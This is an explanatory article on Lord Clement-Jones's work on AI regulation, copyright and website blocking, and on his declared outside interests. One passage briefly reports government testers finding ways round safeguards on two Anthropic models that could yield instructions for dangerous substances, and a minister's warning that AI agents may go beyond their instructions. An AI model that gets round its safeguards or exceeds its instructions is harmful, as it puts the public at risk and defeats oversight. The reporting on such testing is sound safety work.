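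Australia gave him a better example. It had relied on voluntary guidance since 2019, and White & Case's *Australian AI Update* notes that as late as August 2025 the country's Productivity Commission advised against mandatory guardrails. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national AI standards and a new Office of AI, with legislation expected in 2027. In the Lords the next day, Clement-Jones said that ministers had followed Australia on social media for under-16s and asked whether they would follow it on AI. According to Westminster Brief, the minister repeated that a context-specific approach was right. Australia has not yet written its standards, so nobody can tell how well they work, but its government decided after years of voluntary guidance that this approach was not enough.

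### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

With no AI bill to amend, Clement-Jones turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules requiring operators of essential services to protect their networks and report serious incidents. A minister told the Lords, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the bill extends these rules to data centres, companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and firms that run other organisations' IT.

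Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, tabled an amendment adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a relevant digital service, alongside search engines. In their note in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, they describe it as a probing amendment, which members table to make a minister explain the government's position. It would have brought AI providers directly under the security rules, but the minister refused it in September.

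The government was already reconsidering. Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AI agents might behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" that build AI to judge and control its dangers. He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents and said the government would look again at the cyber bill.

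A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to come later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it went much further, letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. She said an energy company's use of a model might be enough to subject its developer to the rules as a critical supplier. She complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the powers, on 26 October, at the last substantive stage for amendments.

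The new clause gave Clement-Jones much of what he wanted on AI, but in a form he had just objected to. It went well beyond the amendment that the minister had refused some weeks earlier, and it covered developers, as Clement-Jones had been demanding since January. It also relied on broad ministerial powers and left the detail for later. On 7 September Clement-Jones had moved amendments to the same bill in response to the Lords committee that checks such powers, calling the issue a "non-negotiable constitutional principle". The minister had agreed to consider that committee's recommendations before the next stage.

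### The case for leaving AI to existing regulators

The government's best argument is that the risks of AI depend on what people use it for. An error in a film recommendation hardly matters, but one in a drug trial could kill someone. The medicines regulator already knows what evidence to demand of a new drug, and a general AI regulator would have to learn that, along with banking, energy and the law. Lloyd argued in June that consistency is not always the priority, because Parliament has given regulators different duties, such as protecting consumers or cutting carbon emissions. She added that a separate AI regulator for legal services would duplicate existing bodies and create uncertainty.

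The lack of an AI Act does not leave AI outside the law either. Data protection and equality law apply when employers or lenders use it, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their revenue under the Online Safety Act. In January 2026 ministers asked 19 regulators for plans to support safe innovation with AI. Ministers can also legislate for a specific danger, as they did with the October clause, and that may well be quicker than a general bill. Harper, who favours a short law himself, warned against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act and still talking about legislation in seven years' time.

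Holmes found the weak point in this by asking what happens in a field with no competent regulator. Recruitment is one such field. Clement-Jones told peers in July that software filters a growing share of applications for entry-level jobs before any human sees them. A rejected applicant has rights under data protection and equality law, but has no recruitment regulator to complain to and may not know that software was involved. Lloyd's answer, that regulators understand their sectors, does not address this case. There are remedies besides a new regulator. Harper's short law would impose common principles on existing regulators, and disclosure duties like those in Clement-Jones's own bill would help the applicant more directly.

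Clement-Jones and the government both say that safety and growth go together, but they disagree about which rules are worth having. The Conservative Lord Young of Acton disagreed with both, arguing that new rules favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over small ones that cannot. Smith pointed to Britain's dependence on foreign models and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has an AI Act and Britain does not, so these figures suggest that a general law might delay or prevent some releases. But the difference is only four percentage points, and the Act may not explain all of it.

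They are furthest apart on voluntary testing. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but cannot compel developers to cooperate. By January 2026 it had tested more than 30, and Lloyd told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Young saw Anthropic's decision to submit its Mythos model as a sign that companies have commercial reasons to be careful. In June, Clement-Jones drew the opposite conclusion from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Before the public launch, the institute had found ways round their safeguards, some of which might let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. He complained that the release had gone ahead anyway.

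Both accounts can be true, because under a voluntary system a company can fix some of the problems that testers find and choose to release the model with the rest unresolved. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed making the institute independent and establishing it in law, so that a future government could not simply close it. That would protect the testing, but answering Clement-Jones's complaint would also require a power to delay or block a release.

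## Copyright campaigns and the dispute over his outside interests

Clement-Jones campaigned for copyright owners long before AI companies began training models on their work. In March 2010, while he was his party's culture spokesman and co-chaired DLA Piper's government relations practice, he won a Lords vote on giving courts a new power to block websites. The plan caused a revolt among Liberal Democrats, and critics asked whether his legal work had influenced it.

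### How amendment 120A would have worked

Labour's Digital Economy Bill mainly targeted peer-to-peer file-sharing, in which people copy music and films from one another's computers. Clause 17 would also have let the Secretary of State change copyright law by order, with much less scrutiny than an Act receives. Clement-Jones wanted to delete that power and instead target websites that offered pirated material. In his speech, reproduced in SCL's *Digital Economy Bill* (2010), he said about 35 per cent of online infringement took place outside peer-to-peer networks. Many of the sites were abroad, beyond the reach of British courts.

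His solution, amendment 120A, was to act against internet providers in Britain. If a film company found its films on a file-hosting site in Russia, it could ask the High Court to order a provider to block the site. It would first have to notify the provider and the site's operator of the application. The judge would consider whether a substantial proportion of the site's content infringed copyright, and whether the operator and the provider had taken reasonable steps to deal with it.

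If the company won, a provider that had ignored a written request to block the site would normally have to pay the company's legal costs. This gave providers a strong reason to block a site as soon as they received a request, without waiting for a judge to rule.

On 3 March the Lords passed, by 165 votes to 140, a linked amendment, 54A, which referred to the new injunctions in an earlier clause. According to UK Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill* (2010), 100 Conservatives and 49 Liberal Democrats voted for it.

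### The record industry's draft

Nine days later, ISPreview's *UK BPI Revealed as Source of ISP Website Blocking Amendment 120A* (2010) reported that the amendment matched a draft by the BPI, the record companies' trade body, "nearly word for word". The Open Rights Group, a digital freedoms campaign group, had published the leaked draft. ITPro's *Latest Digital Economy amendment sticks to lobbyist proposal* found only one difference, an added reference to national security.

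The BPI replied that all sides in the debate wrote their proposals as draft law, and that the opposition parties had changed this one before tabling it. In Open Rights Group's *BPI drafted web blocking*, the campaigners acknowledged that they wrote amendments for parliamentarians too, but objected that the BPI had twice got its ideas into the bill almost whole, on a subject that affected everyone's freedom of speech. Lord Whitty, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the parties had been "captured by a producer interest". He named Clement-Jones, though he called him a "decent and liberal chap", according to b2fxxx's *3rd Reading Digital Economy Bill in the House of Lords* (2010).

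It is not unusual for a peer to use an outsider's draft, and a licensing lawyer wrote Clement-Jones's Live Music Bill. But that bill was debated publicly for years, whereas the blocking clause went to a vote before internet companies and users had much chance to comment.

### The revolt and his defence

Jim Killock, the Open Rights Group's director, compared the amendment to libel law. Silicon UK quoted his warning that the expense and threat of a court case would be enough to create a "chilling effect". His group also feared that providers would routinely block sites where users post their own material.

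Twenty-five Liberal Democrat parliamentary candidates made similar points in an open letter, which Lib Dem Voice published in *Twentyfive Lib Dem PPCs sign letter asking Lib Dem parliamentarians to think*. They welcomed the idea of judges deciding these cases instead of a minister. But they called the power to block whole sites "draconian and unworkable", and thought rich claimants would use it against critics who could not afford to defend themselves. The heads of BT, Virgin Media and Google's British business also signed a protest letter to the Financial Times, which Index on Censorship reproduced.

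Clement-Jones replied on the same party website that the amendment "depoliticises the process". Both sides could put their case to a High Court judge, who would have to consider human rights and whether the copyright owner had tried to offer legal access to the material. The amendment would also remove clause 17, which he considered far more dangerous. He denied that his party was trying to censor the internet.

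He was right about clause 17 but overstated the safeguards. He wrote that a court would grant an injunction only if the copyright owner had first asked both the provider and the site to act, but the text that SCL printed has no such condition. Under that text, the request to the provider affected only who paid the costs, and a site operator might first hear of the complaint when the court application arrived. The text also does not mention human rights or legal access, though peers may have added both before the vote.

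The party's culture team also defended the amendment in Lib Dem Voice's *Digital Economy Bill parliamentarians reply to prospective candidates*. The team listed four conditions for an injunction and said they made it impossible to block YouTube. Readers pointed out that the judge only had to "have regard" to these matters, so none was strictly a condition. The team admitted that the wording could be improved and invited the Open Rights Group to a meeting.

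### What became of the clause

The party's spring conference passed an emergency motion against the bill that weekend, according to Horten's *UK government to draft website blocking amendment to Digital Economy Bill* (2010). On 15 March the minister, Lord Young of Norwood Green, told the Lords that the clause was unenforceable because it did not comply with a European directive on technical standards, and he promised a replacement. Pinsent Masons' *Government will reintroduce site-blocking power in Commons* reported that Clement-Jones withdrew his proposal and accepted that he should have consulted more widely. He asked for an assurance that the government would not bring back clause 17.

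The replacement was narrower than clause 17 but again left the details to ministers, who could make regulations allowing courts to block sites. By late March the Liberal Democrats opposed blocking altogether, according to ISPreview's *UK Liberal Democrat Party Takes Tougher Line on Digital Economy Bill* (2010).

MPs passed the new clause in the rush to finish the bill before the general election. On 8 April Clement-Jones asked the Lords to reject it and lost by 32 votes to 124. *Bill targeting illegal file-sharing to become law* (Randall, 2010) reported his complaint that the government was "abjectly bowing to the Conservative front bench". UK Parliament's voting list shows that Howard, the Conservative who had co-sponsored amendment 120A, voted against him. Whitty was the only Labour peer to support him.

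Five weeks after winning a vote for website blocking, he led a vote against it. He consistently objected to ministerial powers, and did so again over the bills of 2026. The revolt in his party probably influenced him too.

Ministers never used the new power, and Parliament repealed it in 2015. From 2011 judges used section 97A of the existing copyright Act to order internet providers to block piracy sites. The providers had correctly argued in 2010 that this section was sufficient. But court-ordered blocking, the principle Clement-Jones had defended, became routine.

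### Questions about DLA Piper's clients

Monica Horten, a policy analyst, made the most direct allegation about Clement-Jones's motives. In *UK Liberal Democrats rise against Net blocking* (2010), she noted that DLA Piper advised media companies and handled online copyright disputes, and claimed that he stood "to personally benefit" from the bill. She identified no client who had asked for the amendment and no payment connected with it. The two clients she found in his register entry were a drug company and a medical technology firm. As a partner, he might have gained a little from any growth in the firm's copyright work, but a solicitor in Parliament could face the same charge over most commercial legislation.

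The issue came up in the Lords on 23 July 2013, when he was the firm's London managing partner. He had proposed repealing section 73 of the copyright Act, which let cable companies carry the main public service channels without paying for the copyright. Repeal would help ITV and other commercial broadcasters at the expense of pay-TV companies. Lord Foulkes of Cumnock, a Labour peer, interrupted to ask whether the subject was linked to the interest Clement-Jones had registered.

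Clement-Jones replied that there was "no connection at all", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property Bill* (2013). Foulkes asked whether that meant none of DLA Piper's clients had an interest in the matter. Clement-Jones answered that they were not his personal clients, so the code of conduct did not require him to register or declare them. Foulkes said he was not challenging the declaration and only wanted to know whether any clients were affected. Clement-Jones then said the firm had about 80,000 clients, some of whom were bound to have an interest in almost everything the House debated.

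That was a reasonable description of a very large law firm, but it was also a retreat from the earlier claim of "no connection at all". Most of the reply concerned the rules, although Foulkes had asked about the facts. Parliament repealed section 73 in 2017.

### What peers must declare

Under the code that applied in 2013, peers had to declare any relevant registered interest aloud when they spoke. Peers who gave clients political or public affairs advice had to name the clients they dealt with personally, but a law firm partner did not have to list all the firm's clients. The code also banned peers from taking payment for parliamentary advice or services.

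These basic duties still apply, both to speeches and to written questions to ministers. According to an official answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), a peer must declare any registered interest relevant to a question, and a symbol appears beside the question so that readers can look up the interest. Peers declared interests for 97 questions in 2025.

In cases like the one Foulkes raised, the rules allow a listener to learn that a peer works for a law firm without learning whether the firm's clients would gain from the peer's proposal.

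### AI training and the 2025 data bill

Companies train generative AI models on enormous collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Writers, musicians and publishers objected that they would have to police the use of their work, often without knowing who had copied it.

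On 18 March 2025, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) announced that Clement-Jones would be its chair, which gave him a formal role in this dispute. The writer-owned society collects payments for secondary uses of writers' work, such as photocopying, and campaigns on copyright. It had more than 125,000 members and had paid out over £700 million since 1977, according to ALCS (2025). Its chief executive, Barbara Hayes, said his knowledge and experience would be "key to ensuring writers are fairly compensated" as AI developed.

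That spring the dispute centred on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which also covered many other uses of data. Baroness Kidron led the campaign to make AI developers tell copyright owners which works they had used. A novelist who does not know that a company has copied her books cannot sell it a licence or sue. On 19 May Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats, declared his post at the society and offered the "extremely strong support of all on these Benches" for Kidron's latest motion, according to UK Parliament. Peers voted for versions of the requirement several times, and the Commons removed it each time.

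Ministers agreed that creators needed more information, but argued that a data bill was the wrong place to settle the matter. They wanted to decide on disclosure together with licensing and technical standards, after studying the replies to their consultation. A developer may train on billions of web pages whose owners it cannot easily identify, so a duty to list every work might be unworkable. Kidron's supporters feared that companies would finish copying what they wanted while ministers consulted. The bill became law in June 2025 without the duty, though the government promised a report and further talks.

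Parallel Parliament's *Technology Adoption Review* (2025) records that on 17 November Clement-Jones declared the authors' society and his consultancy at DLA Piper as interests before asking about the first of those talks, due the next day. He suggested that a failure to bring forward a bill afterwards would "demonstrate the influence of big tech". Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that it was premature to decide on legislation before the discussions had finished. Clement-Jones raised AI developers' use of creative work again in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Streaming and Cinema Sector* (2026).

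Later that month ministers said the opt-out was no longer their preferred option. Their report found that the creative industries wanted more transparency but disagreed about what developers should disclose. In August the government was still considering a legal duty, according to its reply to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*. It would not change copyright law unless confident that the changes were workable and would support both industries.

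Andy Burnham's reorganisation of departments had also made it unclear who was responsible for the policy. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked which minister was now in charge. Her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), noted that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take. The courts are meanwhile dealing with part of the problem. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* described Getty Images' attempt in November 2026 to have the Court of Appeal hold the AI company Stability AI liable for infringement, after the High Court rejected Getty's case.

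Kidron, Clement-Jones and their allies have so far helped to stop a change that copyright owners disliked, but they have not won the disclosure rule they wanted.

### His outside roles

Clement-Jones has been a consultant on AI policy and regulation at DLA Piper since 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Interests declared by members of the Special Public Bill Committee*. This is also his main subject in the Lords. A June 2026 copy of his entries in Parliament's register names the firm but not the clients he advises or his fee.

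Several of his other current and recent roles overlap with his parliamentary work:

| Role | Dates |
|---|---|
| Chair, Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society | since March 2025 |
| Ambassador, Anti-Copying in Design, which campaigns for designers' rights | registered January 2023 |
| Chair of council, Queen Mary University of London | 2017 to 2025 |
| Chair, Trust Alliance Group, which runs ombudsman services | 2016 to 2025 |
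| Advisory board member, KCS Group Europe, a security and intelligence firm | until January 2023 |
| Consultant, Big Innovation Centre, India | until May 2021 |

The authors' society says his chairmanship at Queen Mary began in 2016, while UK Parliament gives 2017. The last consultancy in the table has the same name as the think tank that runs the secretariat of his parliamentary group on AI.

He has also registered travel and hospitality. Two Dubai government bodies paid for his flights and accommodation in April 2025, when he spoke about AI regulation at the city's AI festival. The Music Venue Trust and the concert company AEG gave him a ticket to see Paul McCartney in December 2024.

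### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The case for allowing such work is that the Lords depends on members who know a subject from working in it. A lawyer who advises on AI rules knows where companies find them unclear or easy to avoid. The chair of a collecting society knows how licences work and what it costs to distribute small payments to thousands of writers.

Declaring an interest lets listeners allow for it but does not remove it. The authors' society could gain directly from the policies he supports, because developers that have to pay for writers' work may well buy collective licences. The society announced his appointment as a way to "more effectively fight for the rights of its members", so it plainly valued his political experience.

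The post probably did not create his views, since he was promoting copyright owners' interests in Parliament 15 years before he became chair, and the society described him as a longtime supporter. It could still affect which issues he spends time on and how readily he would accept a compromise that writers disliked.

Clement-Jones's role at Trust Alliance Group raises the same difficulty. He was its chair in 2024 when he proposed an independent service to settle disputes about automated government decisions. He knew from experience how such services worked. An organisation like his might have wanted to run this one, but there is no evidence that this was why he proposed it.

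The DLA Piper consultancy is harder to assess because outsiders do not know whom he advises. A general AI law would probably bring work to firms that explain regulation, whatever the law required. His clients might be developers that oppose strict rules, publishers that want them, or companies that need to comply. Solicitors owe their clients confidentiality, so he may not be free to name them. He could still say what kinds of business he advises, and other peers would learn more from that than from the firm's name.
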